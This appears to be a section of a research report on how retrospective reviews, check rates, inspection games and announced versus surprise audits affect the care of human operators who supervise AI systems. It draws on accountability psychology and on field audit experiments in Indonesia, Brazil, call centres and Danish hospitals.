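In the flight task, people who followed wrong instructions might have looked at the gauges but trusted the aid more, or they might never have looked. Skitka tested this with three sets of written scenarios, about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. Each scenario showed the computer's recommendation alongside the gauge reading and stated how reliable each was. People showed no general preference for the computer. When both sources recommended some action, people followed the more reliable one.

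This suggests that people in the flight task mostly failed to look, although the 2000 experiment attributed errors of commission partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better. A failure to look is easier to detect in a retrospective review than misplaced trust, because a reviewer can ask an operator which documents they consulted and can often compare the answer with a log.

Older research on accountability, which did not involve machines, explains why expecting questions might make people check. Wilkins describes several experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to whatever information they received first, and were less quick to blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation explained. In another experiment, people who expected to defend their position to someone with a different view either shifted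 it or thought about it in a more complex way. An operator whose screen shows the machine's answer before the evidence is in particular danger of giving that answer too much weight.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. People who don't know the reviewer's view have to prepare for any objection, most obviously by examining the evidence, while those who know it can simply give the answer the reviewer wants. If clerks believe that managers like to see them agree with the software, expecting a review gives them another reason to agree.

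It matters when operators learn that they may be reviewed, because people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A review always takes place after the decision, but operators can know beforehand that one is possible. A company that announces its reviews only after an accident gets the disadvantages of accountability with little of the benefit, at least for the decisions it is about to examine.

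Wilkins objects that people at work usually know who will judge them. The objection is fair, and it probably becomes stronger over time as operators learn what each reviewer likes. An employer could partly address this by having reviewers question agreements with the machine as well as disagreements, so that neither is the safe choice.

### Judging how people decided, or how it turned out

Reviewers can ask how an operator reached a decision (process accountability) or only whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock's review favours process accountability. People who have to justify their process can improve their standing by examining more evidence, while those judged only on an outcome they don't fully control may put more effort into protecting themselves. After a close call, for example, pilots who answer to supervisors in their organisation are less likely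 to think about how they could have acted differently. A retrospective review that makes operators more guarded could therefore reduce what they learn from their mistakes.

Outcome accountability can still work well. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts became more accurate than people held accountable for their reasoning. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study also improved when they were held accountable for accuracy, which is closer to an outcome than to a process. In both studies, people faced many questions where their own care or skill could change the result.

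Operators of reliable AI systems rarely face such questions, so their outcomes are a poor measure of their care. The engineer in the earlier example approves 100 requests a day, of which one in 2,000 is dangerous. If a reviewer picked 1% of the approvals at random, they would examine 220 over 220 working days. If the reviewer asked only whether each approval did any harm, an engineer who had read none of the requests would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect record. If the reviewer instead asked what the engineer had looked at before approving, any of the 220 could reveal that the engineer was not reading the requests.

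For most operators, then, reviewers should ask mainly about the process. The risk that knowing the outcome will bias the reviewer's own judgement is a separate reason to do so. But if a reviewer accepts a completed checklist as proof of care, operators will learn to complete checklists rather than to take care. Reviewers need to ask about the particular case, such as why an engineer thought it safe to run a script from an unfamiliar source.

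Bodkin and colleagues propose similar questions. Their audits resemble an oral exam on how a contribution is designed, how its code behaves and how the staff produced it. But an engineer could put off studying the work until they hear that an audit is coming. Last-minute study would help less if they had to explain what they knew when they approved the work.

### With nobody in the room

In most of these experiments a researcher was nearby, and people may work harder in front of an authority figure whether or not they expect to explain anything. A retrospective reviewer is usually absent during the work. Wilkins tried to find out whether accountability still matters when the reviewer is absent. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

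The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources the person shared, the person's own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly on the other eight, which included mental workload and how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. Three significant differences are more than one would expect by chance from eleven unrelated measures, but sharing resources affects both scores, so the three results are closer to a single finding than to three independent ones.

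*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes an experiment with the same number of people and much the same design, and may report the same data. It also reports that people who expected to justify their strategy took longer to make decisions. That fits the idea that they thought harder, but the extra time would matter to an employer with a long queue of cases.

An employer can learn little from either account about catching errors. Sharing more with an automated partner is a form of cooperation, and an operator can be very cooperative with a machine that is wrong. The two groups compared in the thesis also differed in two ways. One expected questions, while the other believed there was no record, so knowing about the record might have been enough to cause the difference. Isolating the effect of the interview would have required telling both groups about the recording.

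Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Participants in an experiment may keep an announced review in mind for the whole session. An operator who hears the same announcement on joining a company, and then works for a year without hearing from a reviewer, may reasonably stop thinking about it.

### What willingness cannot fix

An operator who wants to check the machine can still miss a problem. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) called monitoring highly reliable cockpit computers for improbable deviations "a classic vigilance task", and said that human limits in such monitoring had led to accidents and near accidents, particularly when combined with fatigue or a disturbed body clock. Expecting a review gives operators a reason to try to stay vigilant through a long watch, but it cannot make them alert when they are tired.

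Skitka's results fit this limit fairly well. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of silent failures they missed. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, which gives an operator who has decided to be careful a cue to check the gauges. When the aid stays silent, the operator has to keep remembering to check without a prompt, and usually finds nothing.

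Accountability reduced errors of omission in the 2000 experiment, so these errors are not purely involuntary. Students could choose to look at the gauges more often, and those who expected questions about accuracy had a reason to do so. The experiment shows that willing people can watch more closely for a while, but not that they could do so for a whole shift.

For this reason, expecting a review should help clerks and engineers more than safety operators. Clerks and engineers can open the file or read the command at each approval, while safety operators have no definite moment to check before an unannounced failure.

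Lack of effort does not explain every failure that looks like over-reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009), drawing partly on a case study of computer support in health care, argue that several mechanisms can produce such errors, and that the usual remedies, more training or new procedures, do not address all of them. Gaube and colleagues treat motivation as one of several things an overseer needs, along with knowledge, a usable interface and enough time, and say that the conditions for effective oversight of AI are not yet understood. A motivated clerk with ten seconds per case may still approve cases without reading them, and feel worse about doing so.

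### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment could separate unwillingness from involuntary lapses by giving people chances to fail in both ways. Participants might supervise an AI system for four hours, and half would know that a reviewer will later ask how they checked certain cases. The software would record everyone in the same way, and everyone would know this, so the groups would differ only in whether they expected questions.

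Participants could find some of the system's faults only by opening a document. Others would appear for a few seconds on a screen they were supposed to watch, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Failing to open the document is mostly a choice, but failing to notice a visible fault while looking straight at it usually isn't, at least if the same person can easily recognise the fault when rested. If accountability mainly makes people more willing to check, accountable participants should open more documents and look at the screen more often, but still miss many of the faults they look at, especially in the fourth hour.

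The experimenters could also give half of each group a short break every hour, which would restore some attention without giving anyone a new reason to fear a reviewer. If breaks helped participants who expected questions catch more faults late in the session, they must have been missing faults for some reason other than lack of motivation. If breaks helped only the participants who expected no questions, motivation might have most of the same effect as rest, and reviews would be more useful for long monitoring shifts than the research on vigilance suggests. Paying a third group generously for every fault caught would show roughly how much effort alone can achieve.

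Such an experiment would need many more people than the earlier ones, because faults would have to be rare enough to resemble real work. Suppose each participant was given only one fault, and 14% of those who expected no questions caught it, close to the rate in Anthropic's test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 25%, the experimenters would need about 200 people in each group, roughly four times the total that Shah and Bliss tested.

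## How the chance of being checked changes behaviour

An employer that reviews its operators has to choose how many shifts or decisions to check. The experiments on accountability give little guidance, because they mostly compare people who expect questions with people who expect none. Economists assume that an operator weighs the benefit of a lapse against the likely penalty. This assumption is crude, but it can be used to calculate a minimum check rate. Researchers have also tested the idea outside the laboratory, on call-centre staff, Indonesian village officials and Brazilian local governments.

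### The deterrence condition

Skipping a duty saves an operator time or effort. Let b be the value of that saving, p the check rate, s the chance that a review detects the lapse, and F the cost to the operator of being caught. A lapse then costs the operator p × s × F on average, and an operator who cares only about this comparison complies when

p × s × F ≥ b

Suppose a clerk can save effort worth two hours' pay (b = 2) by approving a day's benefit claims without reading them. A reviewer who examines that day has an 80% chance of noticing (s = 0.8), in which case the clerk receives a formal warning, which the clerk would give up 100 hours' pay to avoid (F = 100). If the day were certain to be reviewed, the expected penalty would be equivalent to 80 hours' pay. Two hours is 2.5% of 80, so the employer needs to review one day in 40 to offset the effort saved.

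Poor records quickly raise the required review rate. If the log shows little more than that the clerk clicked "approve", s might be only 0.1, and the employer would have to review one day in five. If s falls below 0.02, no review rate is high enough, because even a guaranteed review would cost the clerk less than two hours' pay on average. The employer would then have to improve its records before adding reviews.

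F depends on the penalty operators expect, even if the staff handbook prescribes a different one. An Uber operator who knew that managers often settled for retraining instead of the prescribed dismissal would reasonably have expected a lighter penalty. F also includes informal consequences, and for some people the embarrassment of a supervisor watching the video may outweigh any formal sanction. The employer also partly controls the gain b. A clerk with a long queue and a target of four minutes per case gains more by skipping than one with time to spare, so a shorter queue lowers the check rate the employer needs.

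The formula treats a 2.5% chance of losing 100 hours' pay as equivalent to a certain loss of two and a half hours' pay. Cautious people would comply with less frequent checks, while people who assume they will never be caught need more frequent ones. The formula covers only lapses that an operator chooses, not unintended lapses in attention.

### How small rates add up

If an employer reviews each shift with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, an operator has a 63% chance of being reviewed at least once in 100 shifts. If a review has an 80% chance of detecting a lapse (s = 0.8), an operator who lapses on every shift has a 55% chance of being caught at least once.

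Despite these figures, a 1% check rate is too low to deter the clerk in the example. Over 100 days, skipping gains the clerk 200 hours' pay and brings expected penalties of only 80 hours' pay. The gains grow as fast as the expected penalties, so a check rate that is too low for one day is also too low for 100.

Stored records offer a way around this. Suppose that whenever a reviewer catches the clerk, the reviewer also checks the previous 20 working days and the employer penalises every lapse found there. For a clerk who skips every day, the chance that any given day's lapse is eventually found rises from 0.8% to about one in eight. The expected penalty is then more than 12 hours' pay a day, compared with a saving of two hours' pay. A live spot check cannot cover earlier days in this way. The calculation assumes that the employer is willing to impose 21 penalties at once, which few would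 be, but even a much milder version would deter habitual skipping at a 1% checking rate.

Low rates of checking are much less effective against occasional lapses than against habits. A clerk who skips a single day has only a 0.8% chance of being caught for it. When one lapse could kill someone, as with a safety operator, an employer can't rely on a rate that would probably catch a habit only after a few months.

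The chance of being checked also depends on whether the employer samples individual approvals or whole working days. If the employer samples 1% of approvals, an engineer who approves 100 requests a day has a 63% chance each day of having at least one reviewed. Sampling 1% of working days gives the same chance only over 100 days. But a reviewer who sees one approval in isolation is less likely to recognise rubber-stamping than one who sees the whole day, so a lower s partly offsets the gain in p from sampling approvals.

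### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the check rate as fixed, but employers change it in response to what operators do. Game theorists study this with inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it quickly and with high probability. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. Its applications include auditing and environmental surveillance.

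In a simple version with the same clerk, reviewing a day's approvals costs the employer one hour's pay. A day of unread approvals leads to wrong payments worth 25 hours' pay, all of which the employer can recover if the reviewer notices the lapse. The table gives the average result for each side, in hours' pay.

| | Employer does not review | Employer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reads the claims | Clerk 0, employer −1 × 0 = 0 | Clerk 0, employer −1 |
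| Clerk skips the reading | Clerk +2, employer −25 | Clerk −78, employer −6 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the employer reviewed every day, the clerk would always read the claims. The employer would then find nothing and would save money by stopping the reviews. Once the reviews stopped, the clerk would stop reading the claims, and the employer would have a reason to review again.

The outcome is stable only if both sides are unpredictable. If the employer reviews 2.5% of days, the clerk does equally well on average by skipping or by reading. If the clerk skips 5% of days, a review recovers one hour's pay on average (5% × 80% × 25), which is what it costs. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour alone. The same result could describe a large office in which one clerk in 20 is skipping on any given day and the employer cannot tell which, so the clerk doesn't have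 to pick days at random.

If the employer doubles the penalty, so that F = 200, the check rate that leaves the clerk indifferent falls from 2.5% to 1.25%, but the clerk still skips 5% of days. At first the heavier penalty deters the clerk. The reviews then recover less than they cost, so the employer cuts them back until skipping is worthwhile again. The employer ends up doing half as many reviews and still loses an average of 1.25 hours' pay a day. Cheaper reviews would help more. If a review cost half an hour's pay, the clerk would skip only 2.5% of days.

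This result follows from the payoffs in the table, not from workplace observations. It depends on the employer cutting reviews as soon as they stop paying for themselves, and few employers adjust so precisely. But the pressure to cut reviews is realistic, because a manager who sees a year of clean reviews may well ask why the company is paying for them.

The problem is worse when a review cannot undo the harm. An employer can reclaim a wrongly paid benefit, but reviewing a video after a fatal crash cannot help the person who died. In the game, an employer that expects to recover less than a review costs will never review, and the operator will always skip. An employer that judges each retrospective review by what it recovers will therefore do too few, because most of the value of these reviews comes from deterring lapses.

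### Committing to a rate in public

The outcome changes if the employer first announces a check rate and cannot go back on it. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership, and say that it applies naturally to inspection games. If the employer commits to reviewing 3% of days, a clerk who skips the reading gains two hours' pay but loses an average of 2.4, so the clerk reads the claims every day. The employer spends about two minutes' pay a day on reviews, instead of losing 1.25 hours' pay. A heavier penalty also becomes useful, because doubling F lets the employer halve the check rate to 1.5% and get the same compliance.

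A promise to carry out reviews is hard to keep. If the reviews work, they find nothing, and the employer is tempted to cancel them to save money. Operators who expect this will not believe the promise. An employer can make it more credible by giving the reviews to a separate team with its own budget, using a lottery to choose which shifts the team examines, and publishing how many reviews it completes. Brazil's federal audit agency has chosen municipalities to audit with the machine used for a popular national lottery, and broadcast the results of the draw on television.

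Another problem is that a limited number of reviews can run out. Bernhard von Stengel, one of the game theorists behind the 2002 survey, has studied a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods. According to an abstract of his talk published by MS2Discovery, a research institute, the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, as long as inspections remain. A company that can do only ten reviews a month should therefore avoid letting operators know when it has done the tenth, which depends partly on how it times the reviews.

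### Three field experiments

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) is the study closest to ordinary office work. It tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, as the deterrence condition assumes. The researchers experimentally varied the monitoring of staff at telephone call centres and observed how much the staff shirked. A significant fraction behaved as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion of the others did not respond to the changes in monitoring, so a single threshold cannot describe a whole workforce.

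The experiment with the largest change in the check rate was in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages, each about to build a road with government money, typically around $8,800. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit theirs. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

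Olken measured theft without relying on the auditors. His engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. It then compared its estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Nobody had told the villagers about this survey in advance, so they had no reason to prepare for it.

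In villages with the normal audit rate, 27.7% of the money spent on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction were around eight percentage points, but one, which compared only similar groups of subdistricts, was 4.8 points for the roads alone and could have been due to chance. Making an audit certain rather than occasional therefore seems to have prevented a little under a third of the losses.

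The Brazilian experiment, reported in Litschig and Zamboni's *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2011), tested a smaller increase in the check rate. In May 2009 the federal audit agency, working with the researchers, publicly drew 120 municipalities by lot. It announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to tell all 120 mayors. This gave each municipality a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% a year for some 5,400 others. The researchers then compared what auditors found in 30 of the 120 municipalities with what they found in 90 of the others.

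The higher risk of being audited reduced corruption in public purchasing. In the comparison municipalities, about 18% of the money audited was involved in corrupt purchases, and the extra risk cut this by about 10 percentage points. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points from 32%. Nearly all the improvement came from types of purchase in which officials could limit who could bid. Open auctions were less corrupt to begin with and changed little.

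Litschig and Zamboni found no such improvement in health care or cash benefits. In the comparison municipalities, about half of the families surveyed said that community health workers visited them less often than the required once a month. The higher audit risk made no measurable difference, but the estimate was imprecise, and the true effect could have been an improvement or a deterioration of about 20 percentage points. Few families broke the rules of the cash benefit programme at either level of audit risk. For example, about 14% of families in both groups were receiving the wrong amount for their income.

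### Who responded and who did not

These results fit the deterrence condition fairly well once we take s and F into account. Purchasing officials in Brazil had to document every step, so auditors could use that paperwork as evidence against them, and the possible penalties included fines and prison. A health worker accused of missing visits could dispute the family's account, and the worst penalty was losing the job. The same rise in p therefore added much more to the expected penalty for a corrupt purchase than for a missed visit. In the cash benefit programme, neighbours and local administrators could already see how many children a family had, so an audit added little to the existing risk of being caught, which most families were already avoiding.

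This is Litschig and Zamboni's interpretation, and their experiment cannot confirm it. They varied only the audit risk, not the strength of the evidence or the size of the penalty, and purchasing differs from health care in many other ways.

The same reasoning helps explain why almost a fifth of the road money in Indonesia went missing even when an audit was certain. A check rate of 100% does not make punishment certain. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, and very few could have supported a prosecution. In the formula, p was 1, but s and F were still low. Olken's findings about elections support this explanation. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from public exposure. His estimates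 imply that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

Employers can draw a lesson from the villages about what to record. If a reviewer looks at every approval a clerk makes, but the log contains only the time of each click, the clerk is in much the same position as an official whose auditor finds a missing receipt. The evidence looks suspicious but isn't enough to act on. Recording which documents the clerk opened would probably improve compliance more than reviewing the same log again.

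Some of the officials may also have moved their misconduct elsewhere. In the Indonesian villages that expected an audit, project officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. This may have been innocent, since relatives might work harder on a project that will be audited. Litschig and Zamboni likewise could not rule out that corruption moved to money outside the federal audits, or to a later period. If reviewers of AI operators examine only what is easy to measure, such as the time spent on each case, some of the corner-cutting is likely to reappear in whatever they do not measure.

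### Whether returns diminish

A person who follows the deterrence condition exactly changes behaviour at a single check rate. The clerk in the example skips every day at 2% and never at 3%, so raising the rate above 3% achieves nothing more. A workforce responds more gradually because its members have different thresholds. Suppose that out of 100 clerks, 40 always read the claims, 30 would start at a check rate of 2%, 20 more would start at 10%, and ten would not at any rate. The first two percentage points of checking then produce most of the change, and raising the rate above 10% produces none.

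The first increases in the review rate won't necessarily have the largest effect. If nearly everyone changed their behaviour only when the chance of review reached about 5%, raising it from 1% to 3% would achieve almost nothing, and an employer might wrongly conclude that reviews do not work.

The field evidence is thin but leans towards diminishing returns from more frequent checks. Olken says the call-centre study found "substantial evidence" of them. His own experiment compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%, so it cannot show what happens in between. He suggests that auditing 25% or 50% of projects might have achieved most of the benefit, at a cost roughly proportional to the number of audits. He estimated that auditing every project had a net benefit of around $250 per village, and a lower rate might have been even better value.

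In Brazil, an extra 20 percentage points of audit risk cut corruption in purchasing by more than half, measured by the money involved. In Indonesia, an extra 96 points cut the amount of missing money by less than a third. Together, these results don't show how the effect changes as audit risk rises, because the studies measured different things and the officials faced different penalties. In Brazil, Litschig and Zamboni counted the money in any transaction that auditors linked to corruption, while in Indonesia, Olken estimated how much money was actually missing.

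These findings give an employer some reason to start with a modest check rate and spend the rest of the budget on better records. The employer would have a better reason to keep that rate after trying at least two others on comparable groups of operators.

### The rate that operators believe

In the deterrence condition, p is the operator's own estimate of the chance of being checked, because operators can't respond to a rate they know nothing about. An employer that announced reviews but never carried them out might therefore deter operators until they realised that nobody hears from a reviewer.

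Olken's experiment shows that people can respond to a check before it happens. His team measured missing spending before the final audits and found no significant difference between villages that had already been audited once during construction and villages still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected. But in addition to using a letter, the audit agency audited one village in each participating subdistrict early on, mainly to show the others that the threat was real.

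Beliefs about the audit risk may also explain part of the Brazilian result. The letters about the higher risk went to mayors, and Litschig and Zamboni found little evidence that the local press had covered the lottery. Mayors typically appoint the officials who handle purchasing and could easily have warned them, but a nurse at a rural health post may never have heard that the risk had gone up. If so, the nurse had no reason to act differently, which could explain why health care did not improve even if the evidence and penalties had been the same for both.

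J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations of public policy, describes another comparison from Brazil, between municipalities undergoing their first audit and municipalities that had been audited once before. The agency chose municipalities by lot, so both groups faced the same chance of being audited. The municipalities with an earlier audit had significantly less corruption. Living through an audit may have made officials take the risk more seriously, by raising their estimate of how often audits happen, or of how much auditors find and what happens next. Legal action after the first audit could also have removed or restrained some of the worst offenders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of officials' beliefs.

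Retrospective review makes it particularly hard for operators to estimate accurately how often they are checked. An operator whose supervisor sits in the passenger seat knows that a check is taking place, but one whose video is reviewed a week later may never find out, especially if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Suppose an operator hears that the company reviews one shift in 40, and thinks this is as likely to be an empty threat as to be true. If the reviews are real and the company tells people whenever it has reviewed them, there is only an 8% chance of hearing nothing in 100 shifts. An operator who does hear nothing should then put the chance that the reviews are real at about 7%. That lowers the operator's estimate of the check rate to roughly 0.2%, far below the 2.5% that the clerk in the example needed.

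If the company tells operators only about the lapses it finds, a careful operator will hear nothing, however many reviews take place, and may conclude that reviews rarely happen. The company can easily avoid this by also telling operators about clean reviews, or by publishing a monthly count of reviews.

### What nobody has measured for AI operators

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the chance of being checked for people who supervise AI systems and measured how carefully they then worked. Anthropic's test of prompt approvals comes closest, but all the testers faced the same chance of review. So nobody can say whether reviewing 1% of an engineer's approvals would be enough to make the engineer read more of them, or whether it would take 20%.

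The evidence from other fields probably applies best to deliberate breaches that leave a clear record. A safety operator who picks up a phone resembles the Brazilian purchasing official, since the camera provides evidence that is hard to dispute and the penalty can be dismissal. Many engineers are closer to the health workers, since few of the developers in the survey described earlier kept any log of what their AI agents did. Without a log, s may be close to zero, in which case more frequent checks would still find very little.

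The temptation is also different. Officials in Brazil and Indonesia could gain money by breaking the rules, and presumably knew when they were breaking them, whereas an engineer who approves a prompt unread saves a few seconds and may hardly notice making a choice. Because the gain b is so small, a very low check rate might be enough to deter this. But people may not weigh risks and benefits at all when only a few seconds are at stake, in which case the deterrence condition would predict their behaviour badly whatever the check rate.

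A software company could test how the chance of being checked changes behaviour by randomly assigning its engineering teams to check rates such as 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, telling each team its rate, and measuring how many planted test cases the teams caught. To separate the effect of expecting checks from the effect of experiencing them, it could give some teams the same announcement but report completed reviews to only half of them. Assigning whole teams would reduce the risk that engineers with different rates share information, the same concern that led Olken to assign audits to whole subdistricts. The study would also have to run for longer than most. Olken followed a single construction project, and the higher audit risk in Brazil lasted a year, so neither experiment can show whether people still respond to a check rate after several years.

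## Random, scheduled and announced checks

An employer that can make only a fixed number of checks has to decide when to make them and what to tell operators about the timing. It can check on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each month, or choose the dates at random. It can also announce a randomly chosen date in advance, so a random check is not always a surprise. Deterrence depends on how much operators know about the timing while they are working.

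### One check in ten shifts

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers police who can watch only a few miles of a long road. If drivers know which miles are watched, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they face the same small risk on every mile, which may slow them down along the whole road or nowhere. Secrecy therefore works better if that small risk is enough to deter people; otherwise, announcing the location works better.

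The clerk from the previous section saves effort worth two hours' pay by approving a day's claims unread, and a reviewer who examines that day has an 80% chance of noticing. Suppose the employer checks one day in ten. Under the deterrence condition, the clerk reads the claims on any day when skipping them would cost at least two hours' pay on average.

Secrecy works very well if the penalty is a formal warning, which the clerk would give up 100 hours' pay to avoid. Each of the ten shifts has a 10% chance of being reviewed, so skipping the claims on one costs the clerk the equivalent of eight hours' pay on average, and the clerk reads them on all ten. If the employer names the shift in advance, the clerk reads the claims on that shift and skips them on the other nine.

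Now suppose the penalty is only two days' pay, or 16 hours. If the employer keeps the checked shift secret, skipping the reading costs the clerk 1.28 hours' pay per shift on average, so the clerk skips it on all ten shifts. If the employer names the exact shift, the clerk reads on that shift only. The employer can do better by naming six shifts and saying that the check will fall on one of them. Skipping on any of the six then costs about 2.1 hours' pay on average, which is just enough to make the clerk read on all six.

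| What the clerk knows | Shifts read if the penalty is 100 hours' pay | Shifts read if the penalty is 16 hours' pay |
|---|---|---|
| The check could fall on any of the ten shifts | 10 | 0 |
| The check will fall on one of six named shifts | 6 | 6 |
| The exact shift | 1 | 1 |

Few employers could calculate that six is the right number, but the general advice is still useful. An employer with too few checks to deter anyone when they are spread evenly should concentrate them and announce where they will fall. Similarly, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance can be part of a police force's best strategy for minimising crime.

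Lazear also applies the argument to school tests. Students who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so he recommends telling them exactly what the test will require. An employer could likewise announce what reviewers will examine rather than when they will review. Engineers who approve 100 requests a day might ignore a small chance that any one of them will be reviewed, but read carefully if they know that reviewers will concentrate on commands that delete files. But they may then read everything else even less carefully.

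The table assumes that the clerk can't tell whether the check has already happened. If a supervisor visibly carries it out on the third shift, the clerk knows that the remaining seven shifts won't be checked. A clerk who faces the heavy penalty would then read until the check and skip afterwards, which averages 5.5 shifts of reading out of ten instead of all ten. To avoid this, the employer can decide separately for each shift whether to check, with a 10% chance each time. A clerk who has just been checked would then face the same risk on the next shift as everyone else. The employer would still make one check per ten shifts on average, but about 35% of ten-shift periods would contain none and some would contain several.

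### When a fixed schedule is better

A constant chance of being checked is also the best policy for deterrence in a more elaborate model, from *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020). A firm profits from its reputation for quality, and a regulator pays for inspections that reveal the firm's true quality to the public. Quality changes partly by luck, but the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. A firm that knows the inspection date has a strong reason to make an effort shortly before it and a weak one just afterwards. Varas and colleagues call the effort before a known date "window dressing". Inspections that are equally likely at every moment remove this pattern and are the cheapest way to keep the firm making an effort.

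Random timing is less suitable when the regulator mainly wants information. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from inspecting again the next day. It then becomes less certain over time, until another inspection is worth the cost. Because a random inspection may come too early to be informative, such a regulator should wait for a fixed period before inspecting again.

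When both purposes matter, the best policy in the model combines the two. After each inspection the firm gets a fixed period with no inspections, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". When it ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool, where every firm faces the same chance of inspection however long it has waited. The holiday avoids paying for inspections that would reveal little, and the chance of inspection afterwards gives firms a reason to keep working.

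Varas and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with restaurant hygiene inspections, which are typically random, and aircraft safety checks, which US rules require at regular intervals of flying time. They also note that teachers tend to use surprise quizzes for material that students can easily cram, and scheduled exams for understanding that takes sustained study.

Employers can apply the same distinction to operators. Checks for phone use should be a surprise, because a safety operator who knows the date can leave the phone in a locker that day. A test of whether a clerk can recognise the ways an AI system misreads income records can be scheduled, because nobody can learn that skill overnight and any studying the clerk does for the test is useful. The employer may also need the result at a particular time, such as just after a software update or at the end of a new operator's training.

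The inspection holiday is harder to transfer. In the model, a firm has a reason to make an effort even when no inspection is due, because today's effort affects the quality that a later inspection will find. But a clerk who approves claims unread on Tuesday may leave no sign of it in the work that a supervisor watches three weeks later. A guaranteed break from live checks would therefore encourage clerks to skip the reading. A break from retrospective reviews does much less harm, as long as the next review can examine the records from the break.

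Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, give another reason for regular inspections. In their model, an inspector wants the other party to comply and to admit voluntarily when it has not. Compliance in the model is highest when inspections happen at fixed intervals and the inspector suspends them while the other party is reporting a problem. An employer that relies on operators to report their own lapses might therefore gain less from surprise inspections. All of these results come from models in which people calculate their interests correctly, so they are more useful for identifying which considerations matter than for predicting how a particular office will behave.

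### The date of a review and the shift it covers

Retrospective review largely avoids the choice between surprise and scheduling, because the review happens after the conduct it examines. An employer can announce that reviews take place on the last Friday of every month and then pick one of the previous shifts at random. The clerk knows the date of the review but doesn't know, during any shift, whether a reviewer will look at it. Scheduling reviews this way doesn't weaken deterrence, and it makes the reviewer's work easier to plan.

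Companies have to keep records long enough to review them. If a company reviews its operators every 90 days but deletes video after 30, nobody can review the first 60 days of each period. Operators who know the deletion policy can work out when they could use a phone without being caught. To prevent this, the company would have to keep video for the full 90 days or select shifts for review at least every 30 days.

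Reviewing a whole period at once can also weaken deterrence if the penalty is the same for one lapse as for 20. An operator who has lapsed and expects the next review to reveal it has little to lose by lapsing again. The employer can preserve a reason to improve by basing its response on how often the operator lapsed, and by treating an operator who stopped or reported the lapse more leniently than one who continued.

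### Surprise inspections in hospitals

Little evidence directly compares announced and unannounced inspections, and some of it comes from hospital accreditation. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (2013) reviewed the scientific literature and found only three relevant articles. A larger test followed in Denmark, where teams of surveyors visit public hospitals to check whether they meet agreed standards.

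*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and had reason to expect the survey in the two days before it. The surveyors visited the announced group on those days but arrived at the other hospitals about three months earlier. The researchers expected the unannounced surveys to find more failures because those hospitals had not been able to prepare.

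The surveyors judged that hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of more than 8,000 assessments in the unannounced group, and in 96.5% of a similar number in the announced group. This difference could easily have been due to chance. However, the margin of error also allows for unannounced surveys finding about 2.5 percentage points more failures, which would be a large increase over the announced group's failure rate of 3.5%.

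Little depended on the results, which may also explain why the groups were so similar. The accreditation agency had agreed not to publish the findings or let the trial affect any hospital's status, so the hospitals that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Critics already saw the accreditation programme as an administrative burden, and the researchers suggest that some managers may have chosen to do nothing, although they could not confirm this. If hospitals do not prepare for an announced inspection, a surprise inspection will find nothing more. Ehlers and colleagues also cite a pilot study of two Australian programmes, in which more organisations seemed likely to fail short-notice inspections than had failed the previous surveys. That study compared different occasions rather than randomly assigned groups, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of surprise.

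The Danish trial suggests that surprise makes little difference when an employer's reviews have no consequences. It provides little evidence about a safety operator who could be dismissed for using a phone, who has a much stronger reason to behave differently when the date of a check is known.

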